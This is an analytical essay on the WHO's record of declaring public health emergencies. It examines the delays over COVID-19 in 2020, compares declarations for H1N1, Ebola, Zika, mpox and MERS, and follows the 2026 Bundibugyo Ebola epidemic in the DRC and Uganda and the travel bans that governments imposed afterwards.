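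Uncertainty about transmission was a much better reason for not declaring an emergency on 22 January than on 23 January. Epidemiologists count the links in a chain of infection as generations, so if a market trader infects his wife and she infects her nurse, the nurse is a third-generation case. A long chain shows that the virus can keep spreading without further contact with the original source. On 22 January, Van Kerkhove said that the WHO had seen no evidence of a third or fourth generation. The next day, Chinese officials reported fourth-generation cases in Wuhan and second-generation cases outside it. The committee also heard a preliminary estimate that each patient infected between 1.4 and 2.5 others, and an outbreak grows when that figure is above 1. The committee's advice stayed the same. China's slowness in sharing data explains much of what went wrong in early January, but it can't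 fully explain the decision of 23 January, because the committee had just received the missing evidence.

China's measures reassured some committee members. According to *WHO Refrains From Declaring Public Health Emergency Now Over Coronavirus Virus Outbreak* (Ren and Fletcher, 2020), the committee learned on 23 January that Wuhan's lockdown was a precaution and did not reflect an unreported change in how the virus was spreading. But the lockdown could not contain people who had already left the city. It was also an odd reason for calm, since a government that shuts in about 11 million people must think something extraordinary is happening.

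Several members also objected that a PHEIC was "restrictive and binary". That was true of the label but not of the accompanying advice, and Tedros did not recommend any restrictions on travel or trade when he did declare a PHEIC. The members may have worried more about how governments would react, and Ren and Fletcher mention the fear of further disruption to travel and trade. Ryan told reporters that recommendations made under a PHEIC were "more binding" in international law, although they are defined as non-binding advice in the regulations. If the people involved in the decision overestimated what a declaration did, they had a reason to hold back that had no basis in the regulations.

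Director-General Tedros flew to Beijing and met Xi on 28 January, and the committee met again two days later. WHO's *Statement on the second meeting* (2020) gives the growth in cases and in the number of affected countries as the reason for meeting again. By then the virus had spread from person to person in three countries outside China. The members agreed that the outbreak now met the criteria, and added that governments should see the declaration "in the spirit of support and appreciation for China". That wording would be unnecessary if a declaration were purely a technical finding. Tedros had needed China's cooperation to get any information, and he would continue to need it.

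### Three delays

The thirty days before the declaration and the weeks after it contain three delays, and different people were responsible for each.

The first delay, in reporting, lasted about three weeks, from the end of December, when doctors in Wuhan already had signs of human-to-human transmission, to 20 January, when China confirmed it. Most of the responsibility lies with the Chinese authorities, who had the patients and the data. But the Independent Panel argues that the WHO could have shortened this delay by itself. The WHO based its advice on the balance of existing evidence, so its warnings stayed mild while there was no proof that the virus spread between people. It did mention the possibility and told health workers to protect themselves. The Panel thinks the WHO could also have told governments to assume that a new respiratory virus spreads between people until the evidence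 specifically shows otherwise. A hospital in Bangkok or Milan acting on that assumption in early January would have used masks and isolation rooms, and would have wasted some effort if the assumption had proved wrong.

The second delay, in the determination, lasted eight days, from 22 to 30 January. The Panel concluded that the outbreak "is likely to have met the criteria" by the committee's first meeting. It acknowledged the benefit of hindsight, but its conclusion hardly depended on it, because half of the committee had thought the same at the time, with the same information.

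Two official reviews disagreed about how far to blame the rules for these first two delays. The Panel called the regulations "a conservative instrument" whose confidentiality, step-by-step verification and emphasis on what governments should not do held back rapid action. It wanted the WHO to have the authority to publish information and send expert missions immediately. The IHR Review Committee, a group of 20 experts, placed more of the blame on how states and the WHO had used the rules. In *Functioning of the International Health Regulations during COVID-19* (2021), Okwo-Bele, a member of that committee, described its 40 recommendations as ways to strengthen the implementation of the regulations. One was that each state should give its office for dealing with the WHO the legal authority and seniority to get answers from the rest of the government.

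Each review seems right about a different delay. In early January the WHO lacked powers it could have used, and however diligent it was, it could not send staff into Wuhan without China's consent. On 23 January Tedros had the authority to declare an emergency, though better regulations might have made the decision easier.

The third delay was in national action, and it was by far the longest. Forty-one days passed between the declaration and 11 March, when the WHO first called COVID-19 a pandemic. On 30 January the committee had said that countries could still interrupt the spread if they detected cases early, isolated patients, traced contacts and promoted social distancing. A minority of governments took these steps, some before they had a confirmed case. The Panel called February 2020 "a lost month" for the rest.

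The Panel gave two explanations. Many governments did not appreciate the threat or know how to respond to it, and while the danger remained uncertain, waiting seemed less disruptive than acting. The second problem is harder to fix. A minister who closed schools in early February would have had to answer for the immediate and visible disruption, even though the outbreak it was meant to prevent might not have happened, while a minister who waited could point to other countries that were waiting too. Helen Clark, the former New Zealand prime minister who co-chaired the Panel, said that many countries took "minimal action" after the highest alert the regulations allowed, according to Health Policy Watch's *Lacking Resources & Authority, WHO Was Too Slow To Act Against COVID-19*.

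Governments that moved early often had recent experience of a similar disease. The Panel examined 28 countries and found that those in east and south-east Asia had changed their institutions after SARS, creating clearer chains of command and new central health agencies. South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam were among the countries that contained the virus aggressively. Every country received the declaration on the same day, so whatever made the difference was in place before then.

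### Why the word "pandemic" worked better

By the time Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, the WHO had reports of 118,000 cases in 114 countries. The announcement had no legal effect, because the regulations then in force did not use the word. The WHO had already declared an emergency, the highest alert under those regulations, on 30 January.

Many governments still responded to the second announcement. Few people outside health ministries had ever needed to understand the term "public health emergency of international concern", and the Independent Panel found an apparent lack of understanding during February that it was the highest alert available. The word "pandemic" was more familiar, since health ministries had long had plans for pandemic influenza and newspapers could use it in a headline without explaining it. The WHO was also blunt in its announcement, saying that it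 was alarmed by the extent of inaction as well as by the spread of the disease. The United States declared a national emergency two days later, and Spain declared a state of alarm the day after that.

But it is hard to say how much of this was due to the word "pandemic". Hospitals in several countries were beginning to fill during the same weeks, and the Italian government announced a national lockdown on 9 March, two days before the WHO used the word. Some governments would surely have acted that week whatever Tedros had called the disease. At most, the timing suggests that a familiar word helped ministers justify steps that the number of patients was already forcing on them.

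### How much could an earlier declaration have achieved?

The best-known estimate of what speed was worth comes from Lai, Ruktanonchai and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China*, published in *Nature*. They built a model of how the virus travelled between Chinese cities, using anonymised data on the movements of mobile phones, and included three kinds of measure: restrictions on travel between cities, early detection and isolation of patients, and limits on contact between people. They estimated that mainland China had about 114,000 cases by 29 February and would have had 67 times as many without the measures. They then ran the model again with the same measures starting earlier:

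| Measures start earlier by | Reduction in cases by 29 February |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 66 per cent |
| 2 weeks | 86 per cent |
| 3 weeks | 95 per cent |

These figures are consistent with cases doubling every four and a half to five days. At that rate, acting a week earlier leaves about a third as many cases, and acting three weeks earlier leaves about a twentieth. Each day of earlier action prevents roughly 13 per cent of the cases that would otherwise occur.

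The one-week figure from Lai and colleagues estimates the effect of starting China's control measures earlier. Those measures did not depend on a declaration, since the government closed Wuhan a week before the WHO declared an emergency. The figure therefore can't show that the committee's hesitation over the eight days between 22 and 30 January tripled the size of the epidemic. The model also counts only cases in mainland China and assumes that the measures would have been just as strict if they had started earlier. Outside China, the value of a declaration depends on how many days sooner it leads governments to act.

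Declaring the emergency on 22 January would probably have led most countries to act only slightly sooner. By the same arithmetic, a typical government that acted two days sooner would have had about a quarter fewer cases in the first wave, which would have been worthwhile but would not have changed the course of the pandemic. Acting the full eight days sooner would have avoided about two thirds of those cases. The slow response in February suggests that the lower figure is nearer the truth, because governments that let 41 days pass after the declaration on 30 January would probably have let most of 49 pass after an earlier one. Countries that were ready to act on a WHO declaration might have used the extra week well, although several of them were already acting without one.

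Earlier reporting could have achieved more. If China had confirmed human-to-human transmission in the first week of January, its own measures might have started two weeks sooner, and fewer infected people would have left the country. In the model, starting the measures two weeks sooner gives an 86 per cent reduction. With only a few dozen known patients, however, the government might not have reacted to the evidence as quickly as it did in late January.

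The Independent Panel goes further and argues that aggressive containment in February could have prevented the pandemic. Some countries did contain the virus within their borders, but stopping it worldwide would have required nearly every government to succeed at the same time, including those with few tests and weak hospitals, against a virus that people could pass on before they felt ill. It seems safer to estimate that aggressive containment would have made the first wave slower and smaller, which would still have given hospitals time to find masks and oxygen.

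## Have other outbreaks been declared consistently?

Between 2009 and 2025 the WHO's Directors-General declared eight PHEICs. In May 2026 Tedros declared a ninth, for an outbreak of Ebola disease from the Bundibugyo virus in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and Uganda. The eight earlier declarations came between 13 days and almost a year after the first formal alert, and the slowest was for a disease that killed about two thirds of the people known to have caught it.

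Most of the dates in the table come from *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees* (Mullen, Potter and colleagues, 2020) and from WHO pages such as *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee*. The first alert is the first formal report of the outbreak to or by the WHO.

| Outbreak | First alert | First committee meeting | Determination | End | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 12 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 10 August 2010 | 13 days |
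| Polio | Late 2013 | 28 April 2014 | 5 May 2014 | In force | Some months |
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 6 August 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 29 March 2016 | 138 days |
| Zika | 1 December 2015 | 1 February 2016 | 1 February 2016 | 18 November 2016 | 62 days |
| Ebola, Kivu | 1 August 2018 | 17 October 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 26 June 2020 | 350 days |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 22 January 2020 | 30 January 2020 | 5 May 2023 | 30 days |
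| Mpox, first | 11 May 2022 | 23 June 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 11 May 2023 | 73 days |
| Mpox, second | 23 November 2023 | 14 August 2024 | 14 August 2024 | 5 September 2025 | 265 days |

Committees also met about MERS, yellow fever in 2016, and a small Ebola outbreak in the DRC's Équateur province in May 2018, but no Director-General declared any of them an international emergency.

In five of the eight cases the declaration followed the committee's first meeting, so nearly all the delay came before the experts met. Assembling them takes little time. In April 2009 the first committee met by teleconference within 48 hours of the decision to call it, according to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*. For Ebola in 2014, the WHO took 136 days to convene the committee. Because there is no deadline for the meeting, a Director-General can put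 it off, which also delays the public statement that critics could examine.

### West Africa, 2014

When the WHO published Guinea's notification on 23 March 2014, the country had 49 reported cases and 29 deaths. By the end of the month, laboratories had confirmed the virus in Liberia, and Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity treating many of the patients, called the epidemic unprecedented because cases were so widely scattered. A WHO spokesman replied that the outbreak was still relatively small. On 21 June, MSF said the epidemic was out of control. The committee met more than six weeks later, when four countries had reported 1,711 cases and 932 deaths. The epidemic eventually infected more than 28,000 people and killed more than 11,000.

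*Lack of Cultural Competency in International Aid Responses* says the Ebola outbreak met the legal definition in March. That is debatable, because earlier Ebola outbreaks had ended after a few hundred cases at most, and a committee in March might reasonably have expected the same. By late June it was the largest Ebola outbreak on record and had crossed two borders, and I don't see how anyone could have called it ordinary.

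In March 2015 the Associated Press reported, based on internal WHO emails, that senior staff had discussed in early June 2014 whether to declare an emergency, and worried that doing so would anger the affected governments, damage their economies and interfere with the pilgrimage to Mecca. In July 2015 a review panel under Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam, called the delay unjustifiable and found that the WHO lacked the capacity and culture to run an emergency operation. The panel also suggested an intermediate level of alert, which member states rejected in 2024.

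Three other panels reviewed the response. *The Ebola outbreak, 2013–2016* points out that many of their recommendations repeated what researchers had concluded after a 1995 Ebola outbreak in the Congolese city of Kikwit. *Strengthening the Detection of and Early Response to Public Health Emergencies* proposes making a country's need for outside help a primary condition for a PHEIC. The regulations mention that need only as one consideration among several. The change would probably have brought the 2014 declaration forward by months, since Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had too few doctors to cope almost from the start.

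### Kivu, 2018 to 2019

Four years later Ebola broke out in North Kivu and Ituri, eastern provinces of the DRC where armed groups were fighting. The committee advised against a declaration three times and recommended one at its fourth meeting.

| Meeting | Cases | Deaths | Advice | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2018 | 216 | 139 | No | Low global risk, no exported case |
| 12 April 2019 | About 1,200 | About 750 | No | "No added benefit" |
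| 14 June 2019 | About 2,100 | About 1,400 | No | Formal recommendations would not improve the response |
| 17 July 2019 | 2,522 | 1,676 | Yes | First case in the city of Goma |

At the first meeting, the committee rated the risk of regional spread as very high, according to WHO's *Statement on the October 2018 meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2018). But the experts pointed out that "not a single case has been exported" (Ravelo, *No emergency declaration for Ebola, WHO says*, 2018). The definition is based on risk, so a very high risk to nine neighbouring countries should have been enough for a declaration.

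In June the virus reached Uganda. The committee agreed that this was international spread and that the outbreak was extraordinary, but still advised against a declaration. The only remaining criterion was the need for a coordinated international response. According to WHO's statement on the June meeting (2019), the committee urged the international community to increase its funding for the response, which was $54 million short of the $98 million it needed. Members also "extensively debated" the effect of a declaration and its possible unintended consequences.

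The committee had reasons to be cautious. Cases had fallen over the previous five weeks, responders were vaccinating contacts, and the WHO had long since put the outbreak at its own highest operational level, so a declaration would not have released many more WHO staff. Tedros warned in July that if neighbouring countries closed their borders, people would use unmonitored crossings and spread the virus further. These are good reasons to ask what a declaration would achieve, but under the regulations the committee advises on whether the event meets the definition, which does not mention "added benefit". Pielke's *WHO Declarations of Public Health Emergencies Need to Better Use Expert Advice* quotes David Fidler, an international lawyer, who called the committee's conduct "an abuse of its role under the IHR".

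A case in Goma, a city of almost two million people on the Rwandan border, changed the committee's mind. The earlier Ugandan cases were international spread, but the Goma case was not, because Goma is in the DRC. CIDRAP's *WHO declares public health emergency over DRC Ebola* reports that the chair, Robert Steffen, said on the day of the declaration that the threat was still regional and not global. WHO's *Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2019) quotes Tedros as saying that it was "time for the world to take notice". By then the outbreak had almost twelve times as many cases as at the first refusal.

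### Mpox, 2022 and 2024

Mpox, a viral disease that causes a painful rash, had circulated in central and west Africa for decades. In May 2022 it began to spread among people in Europe who had not travelled there. The committee met on 23 June and advised against a declaration by 11 to three, according to Fortune (2022). Over the next month the count rose from more than 3,000 cases in 47 countries to more than 16,000 in 75, with five deaths. At the second meeting, on 21 July, nine members opposed a declaration and six supported one.

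Tedros declared a PHEIC two days later. He argued that the disease had spread quickly around the world in ways that scientists understood too little. The members who disagreed pointed to the small number of severe cases, and some feared that a declaration would stigmatise gay and bisexual men, who made up most of the patients.

Whether the WHO's Director-General overruled the committee on monkeypox depends on what counts as advice. Kupferschmidt's *WHO chief declares monkeypox an international emergency* reports the WHO's position that the members had reached no consensus and so had given no advice to reject. But in January 2020, under the same Director-General, the WHO had treated an even split over COVID-19 as advice against a declaration. The regulations have no voting rule to settle which reading is right. One of Kupferschmidt's interviewees said governments need to trust "that the process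 is the same each time".

On the substance, Tedros followed the definition more closely than the majority did, because it has no minimum death rate and the outbreak was clearly international. Later events don't settle whether he was right. The WHO had counted about 87,000 cases and 140 deaths by the end of the emergency in May 2023, but vaccination and changes in behaviour helped reduce the numbers, and some of that would have happened without his declaration.

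The second mpox emergency concerned a new variant, mostly in the DRC. The WHO published a bulletin about the Congolese outbreak in November 2023, but the committee did not meet until August 2024. By 17 August the outbreak had caused more than 15,600 reported cases and 537 deaths. This time Tedros declared a PHEIC on the day of the first meeting, one day after the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention had declared an emergency for the continent under its own rules. The declaration came 265 days after the bulletin, compared with 73 days between the alert about Europe and the first mpox declaration, even though the second outbreak had caused over a hundred times as many deaths by the time of its declaration.

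### MERS, 2013 to 2015

Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) is a coronavirus disease that people catch mainly from camels and in hospitals. It kills about a third of known patients. The WHO learned of it in September 2012 and convened a committee in July 2013. The committee met ten times in just over two years and never recommended declaring an emergency.

The main argument against declaring an emergency was that the virus had not shown sustained transmission from person to person and that outbreaks stayed largely within health facilities. In 2015, however, one traveller returning to South Korea started a chain of 186 confirmed cases and 38 deaths. In its last statement, that September, the committee warned that countries remained at "significant risk for further outbreaks".

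Judged by its outcome, not declaring an emergency over MERS was one of the WHO's better decisions. MERS had caused fewer than 900 deaths by May 2020 and never became a pandemic. The 2018 decision not to declare one over Équateur also turned out well, as that outbreak ended within about two months with 54 cases. Both times the committee issued advice without a declaration, and over MERS it did so for two years. Its meetings partly served as the lower level of alert that the regulations lacked.

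### The complaint about swine flu

Only the first declaration was widely attacked as excessive. In April 2009 a new H1N1 influenza virus, soon known as swine flu, appeared in Mexico and the United States, and Director-General Margaret Chan declared a PHEIC on the day the committee met. The WHO's separate six-phase scale for influenza pandemics then stood at phase 3, meaning the WHO had not yet recognised sustained spread between people. On 11 June Chan raised it to phase 6, a full pandemic.

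Most of the costs followed from phase 6, because several European governments had signed contracts to buy vaccine that took effect when the WHO declared a pandemic. France ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated fewer than six million people. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths worldwide. Researchers later estimated the true toll at between 150,000 and 575,000, which is no more than in an ordinary influenza season, though a larger share of the victims were young.

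In June 2010 the *British Medical Journal* and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that scientists who had written earlier WHO guidance on stockpiling antiviral drugs had taken payments from the manufacturers. The WHO had also kept the names of the Emergency Committee's members secret, saying this would protect them from pressure. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused the WHO of causing unjustified fear and wasting public money.

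The IHR Review Committee, chaired by the American physician Harvey Fineberg, reported in May 2011 that it had found no evidence of malfeasance and that no critic had produced direct evidence of commercial influence on the decisions. It also found serious faults. The WHO's pandemic phases took account of how far a virus had spread but not how severe it was, and the WHO had been slow to disclose its advisers' names and interests. The committee was an imperfect judge because the WHO had appointed it, but its finding on malfeasance is plausible, since a new influenza virus spreading in two countries met the definition of a PHEIC as written.

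The swine flu declaration is the closest the WHO has come to an automatic trigger with expensive consequences. Governments had committed to large payments if the WHO made a determination based only on geographical spread, and a mild virus met that criterion.

### What the studies of committee reasoning found

Mullen and colleagues read all 66 public statements from committees that met between 2009 and early 2020, covering nine outbreaks. For each statement, they recorded which of the three elements of the PHEIC definition the committee had cited, along with other factors such as gaps in knowledge or an approaching mass gathering.

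Committees recommended a PHEIC for six of the nine outbreaks. According to the study's coding, they found all three elements at the outset for H1N1, polio and West African Ebola. The Kivu committee accepted the elements in stages over several meetings. The COVID-19 committee never called that event extraordinary, and the first Zika statement mentioned none of the three elements. The 2016 yellow fever committee acknowledged the risk of international spread and the need for more international support, but advised against a declaration.

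The elements were also interpreted differently between outbreaks. Ignorance about the virus helped H1N1 and Zika qualify as extraordinary, but not MERS or COVID-19, though both came from new coronaviruses. The need for international coordination counted towards a PHEIC in West Africa, but for Équateur the committee treated the good coordination already under way as a reason against one.

A later study, *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Hemmat, Amri and Eisenkraft Klein, 2025), extended the count to 101 statements and ten outbreaks, up to November 2023. It confirmed the inconsistency but found explanations had improved. The average statement grew from about 1,000 words before COVID-19 to about 3,000 since, and the 2022 mpox committee was the first to discuss all three elements clearly before giving its view. That committee was also the most openly divided,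 which suggests fuller reasoning won't by itself produce agreement.

The two studies disagree about H1N1. Mullen and colleagues recorded that the committee considered the event extraordinary, while Hemmat and colleagues found no explicit mention of this. The committee's first statement was only 217 words long, and Mullen and colleagues, whose study came earlier, also coded what a statement implied. Both teams used only published statements, so a committee that reasoned carefully in private but wrote a poor summary would look inconsistent, though governments also see only the summary.

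### Which explanations fit

Vague criteria explain part of the pattern. Because "extraordinary" is undefined, two committees could easily treat Zika and yellow fever differently. Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012), in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, concluded that more prescriptive criteria, and training for the people who report outbreaks, could improve notification. But vague wording on its own should lead to hasty declarations about as often as late ones, and most of the complaints are about lateness. Vagueness was also not the obstacle in June 2019, when the Kivu committee accepted the first two elements and then applied a test of its own. Mullen and colleagues recommend written guidance and legal experts on the committees, which would help more with a case like Zika than with one like Kivu.

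Fear of trade and travel restrictions is the explanation that best fits the delays. It appears in the WHO emails of 2014 and the Kivu statements, and it shaped the discussion of COVID-19. The fear is reasonable, because governments have not complied with the WHO's recommendations during past emergencies, as Opinio Juris' *COVID-19 Symposium* (2020) notes. Mullen and colleagues argue that committees have no authority to weigh such matters and should leave them to others. The regulations are less clear-cut, because Article 12 requires the Director-General to consider the risk of interference with international traffic. Arguably, then, the Director-General may weigh the damage a declaration would do, while the committee should say only whether the event meets the definition. In practice, the committee has weighed that damage itself, and the Director-General has usually accepted its conclusion.

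Fear of another false alarm is a weaker explanation. *Lack of Cultural Competency in International Aid Responses* attributes the WHO's hesitation over Ebola in 2014 partly to the backlash over swine flu, which had hastened the organization's retreat from hands-on disease control. With Zika, the WHO seems to have corrected in the opposite direction. In February 2016, months after the reviews of the Ebola response, it declared an emergency at the first meeting because it suspected the virus was harming unborn children. But if committees were simply reacting to the latest criticism, the Kivu committee should also have acted quickly, and it refused three times.

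Deference to the affected state is the hardest explanation to test, because the Director-General's consultations with governments are confidential. Some of the quick declarations came when the affected governments had little reason to object. Brazil had already declared a national emergency over Zika, and the African Union's health agency declared an emergency over mpox in 2024 before the WHO did. MERS raises the most suspicion. The polio committee cited the pilgrimage to Mecca as a reason to extend the polio emergency, but the MERS committee did not count it as a factor in international spread, even though Saudi Arabia, where the pilgrimage takes place, had most of the cases. The published statements can't show whether the Saudi government asked for restraint.

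## What do governments do after a declaration?

In May 2026 Tedros did most of what critics of the earlier declarations had asked for. He declared a PHEIC over the Ebola epidemic in the DRC and Uganda two days after a laboratory identified the virus, without waiting for a committee. By late November the epidemic had killed more than 5,900 people and was still spreading. Money and staff arrived after the declaration, but the virus had already been spreading for about three months. The United States was the first foreign government to make a major response. The day after the declaration, it announced a travel ban of the kind the WHO had just advised against.

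### Two days from laboratory to declaration

Bundibugyo virus is a rarer relative of the virus that caused the West African and Kivu epidemics. Scientists first described it after an outbreak in western Uganda in 2007. It killed 30 to 50 per cent of patients in past outbreaks. On 14 May 2026 the national laboratory in Kinshasa found an ebolavirus in eight of 13 samples from Ituri, in the north-east of the DRC. The next day the laboratory identified the virus as Bundibugyo, and Uganda confirmed a case in its capital, Kampala.

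Tedros made his determination on Sunday 17 May. According to WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), Ituri then had eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Kampala had two confirmed patients, one of whom had died. Both had travelled from the DRC, with no apparent link to each other. These counts were uncertain, and the first version of WHO's announcement included a confirmed case in Kinshasa that it withdrew the same day after a second test came back negative.

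Tedros relied on what the numbers implied. If eight of 13 samples are positive, the confirmed cases are probably a small part of a large outbreak. Two unconnected travellers falling ill abroad within 24 hours also suggest a large outbreak. In January 2020, half of the Emergency Committee had treated the lack of information about COVID-19 as a reason to wait. This time, Tedros listed "significant uncertainties" about the number of infected people among his reasons for declaring an emergency.

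Tedros could declare the emergency before a committee met because both affected governments agreed with him. He told reporters on 20 May that no Director-General had done so before (WHO, 2026). The committee met on 19 May and agreed that the event was a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency, since the WHO rated the risk as high in the region and low worldwide. *Statement by Helen Clark* commended Tedros for going ahead without the committee.

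*Donor dependency and pandemic readiness* reports that the WHO received its first alert, about a deadly illness in Ituri's Mongbwalu health zone, on 5 May. The declaration came 12 days later, which was the shortest wait of the nine declarations and one day shorter than for swine flu.

### Six months of spread

The confirmed figures for the DRC come from the WHO and several papers on the outbreak, including Akem and Oben's *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease* (2026), *National Ebola preparedness policy architecture and health system readiness* and *Characteristics and Monitoring of the 2026 Outbreak of Ebola Disease* (2026). The last row is from Tribune Online's *Ebola* (2026).

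| Date (2026) | Confirmed cases in the DRC | Deaths among them |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May | 8 | Unknown (80 suspected deaths) |
| 27 May | 125 | 17 |
| 11 June | 689 | 139 |
| 21 August | 5,458 | 2,606 |
| 23 September | 7,890 | 3,799 |
| 17 November | 11,613 | 5,678 |
| 24 November | Over 12,000 | Over 5,900 |

By August this was the second-largest Ebola outbreak on record. Weekly confirmed cases in the DRC then held roughly steady, at about 520 between 21 August and 23 September and about 470 over the following eight weeks. On 18 November Tedros accepted the committee's advice to continue the PHEIC (WHO, 2026).

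Uganda declared its own outbreak over on 27 August, after 20 cases. It had received the same declaration as the Congolese authorities, on the same morning and for the same virus. But 14 of its first 19 patients had been infected abroad, so its health workers mostly dealt with travellers and their contacts, while the Congolese authorities were looking for an epidemic that already had hundreds of victims. Kenya and Nigeria also found imported cases in the autumn, and by mid-November both were waiting to complete the 42 days without a new case needed to declare their outbreaks over.

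### Three months before anyone knew

The virus probably jumped from an animal to a person in late January or February. *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* (Mooring, Koval and colleagues, 2026) estimated the date for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The researchers simulated thousands of possible epidemics, each starting with one infected person, and kept those that matched an assumed number of deaths by 24 May. The most likely start was about 19 February if 50 people had died, and about 29 January if 200 had. In August the WHO's Africa director, Mohamed Janabi, said that genetic sequencing also put the start in February (Semafor, *Ebola spread undetected for months, WHO says*, 2026).

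Even the earliest known cases are uncertain. Akem and Oben found no documented symptoms before 24 April, when a health worker fell ill, but WHO officials dated the first confirmed death to 20 April, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

Doctors in Ituri missed the virus for several reasons. Ebola's early symptoms resemble those of malaria and typhoid, which are common there. Local laboratories tested some samples with kits designed for the Zaire species of ebolavirus and got negative results. Anderson (2026), in *WHO*, reported that the only laboratory in the country that could identify Bundibugyo was in Kinshasa, 1,700 kilometres away, and that war had driven health workers from their posts. The virus may also have left traces elsewhere. *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* describes four earlier, unexplained clusters of haemorrhagic fever in the region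 and calls for new tests on them.

Simulations by Mooring and colleagues suggest how much the late start mattered. In a scenario where responders isolated 70 per cent of patients from 24 May onwards, 6 per cent of simulated epidemics reached 10,000 cases by 22 August if 50 people had died by 24 May, and 42 per cent did if 200 had died. The difference between 50 and 200 deaths corresponds to about three weeks of extra spread. The CDC team found no sign that each patient was infecting unusually many others, and attributed the danger mainly to the size of the outbreak when laboratories first confirmed it.

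By comparison, skipping the committee saved about two days. A faster procedure could have saved at most the 12 days between the alert and the declaration. No rule about committees could have shortened the eleven weeks between the likelier of the two start dates and the alert.

Officials argued over who should have found the virus sooner. Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, said the WHO had been "a little late". Tedros replied that the WHO supports countries' own surveillance and doesn't replace it. He also declined to blame American aid cuts, because the problem had been the wrong type of test, not a shortage of tests. *The cost of blind spots*, however, argues that the closure of USAID, the American aid agency, in 2025 weakened the detection of outbreaks. Both could be right, because a laboratory with the right test closer to Ituri would have found the virus earlier but would have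 needed funding. It is hard to show, though, that the lost American money would have paid for that laboratory.

### No vaccine, little money and a war

Ervebo, the vaccine that helped in Kivu, targets the Zaire species. On 20 May Vasee Moorthy, who leads the WHO's research on the outbreak, said the best candidate against Bundibugyo was six to nine months away from clinical trials. A second candidate, developed at Oxford, might be ready in two to three months, but there were no animal data on whether it worked. In August WHO experts recommended trials of Ervebo because a study in monkeys had suggested it might give some protection. At the end of November the WHO was still asking researchers to go faster.

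A vaccine would not have been enough. Responders in Kivu had one and still needed almost two years to end an epidemic in the same provinces, largely because of the fighting. The fighting was worse in 2026. It displaced over 100,000 people in Ituri in the two months before the declaration, and by late November the WHO had verified at least 94 attacks on health care. In one of them, at Cantine-Aloya, armed men killed 66 civilians, including three health workers, according to a joint statement by the UN and its partners (allAfrica, 2026). Responders lost track of three confirmed cases and more than 1,000 of patients' contacts.

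Responders stop Ebola by finding each patient's contacts, checking on them daily for 21 days and isolating anyone who falls ill. People nobody is following fall ill at home and infect their families. Of the 720 deaths recorded in the three weeks to mid-November, 452 happened outside treatment centres, so most of those 452 patients were probably isolated too late or not at all.

Money was short too. The WHO released $3.9 million from its emergency fund in the first days. The Kivu response had needed $98 million for a few months in 2019, and the CDC team thought the 2026 response might need resources on the scale of the West African response. A PHEIC gives the WHO no claim on any government's budget, so it had to ask for contributions. In November its partners were still reporting that late pay for front-line health workers was slowing the response, and asking for funding through 2027.

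The response grew a great deal. According to the joint statement, the number of laboratories rose from two at the start to more than two dozen by November, and there were close to 2,000 treatment beds. Transmission slowed sharply in most of the places where the epidemic began, including Mongbwalu and Rwampara, but the virus spread to other health zones. The CDC model gives some evidence that this work prevented a worse epidemic. With only 20 per cent of patients isolated, 65 per cent of its simulations passed 20,000 cases by 22 August, whereas the DRC had confirmed about 5,500. However, confirmed cases undercount infections by an unknown amount.

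### Travel bans

In his statement of 17 May, Tedros told countries not to close their borders or restrict travel and trade. He said such measures "have no basis in science" and repeated his warning from the Kivu epidemic about unmonitored crossings. The formal temporary recommendations, issued five days later, were milder. In WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), he did not recommend suspending flights or refusing entry "at the time", and he asked governments to report any measures they took.

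By then several governments had acted. Scientific American (2026) reported the US ban, announced on 18 May. The other measures in the table come from Reuters' *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026), AsiaOne's *Ebola travel restrictions 2026* (2026), PBS's *Uganda closes its border with Congo* and allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026).

| Date (2026) | Country | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 18 May | United States | Bars most foreigners who were recently in the DRC, Uganda or South Sudan |
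| 19 May | Jordan | Suspends entry for travellers from the DRC and Uganda |
| 19 May | Bahrain | Suspends entry for foreigners from the DRC, Uganda and South Sudan |
| By 25 May | Rwanda | Refuses foreigners who were in the DRC in the previous 30 days |
| 26 May | Canada | Bars residents of the DRC, Uganda and South Sudan for 90 days |
| Late May | Uganda | Closes its border with the DRC |
| 13 July | United States | Keeps its own citizens in the DRC off commercial flights home until they have spent 21 days in a third country |
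| 23 October | Uganda | Bars transit by anyone who has been in the DRC |

Three of these bans covered South Sudan, which had reported no cases by 27 May. The American ban also widened. It initially exempted permanent residents, but the government removed that exemption within a week and by July was also keeping out some citizens.

The European Union followed the WHO's advice. Its Health Security Committee decided on 22 May that even screening arriving passengers was unnecessary. In June the American government urged European countries to impose travel bans before the football World Cup, and the European Commission replied that it saw no evidence for them. *Screening and monitoring of travellers returning from countries affected by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) found that European countries mostly monitored returning travellers according to their exposure.

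One country's entry ban can still lead another country's airlines to cut flights. The Dutch airline KLM stopped flying to Entebbe, Uganda's main airport, because some countries' entry rules also applied to its crews. Brussels Airlines kept flying but had to change its rosters, since the United States would refuse entry to crew members who had recently been in Uganda or the DRC.

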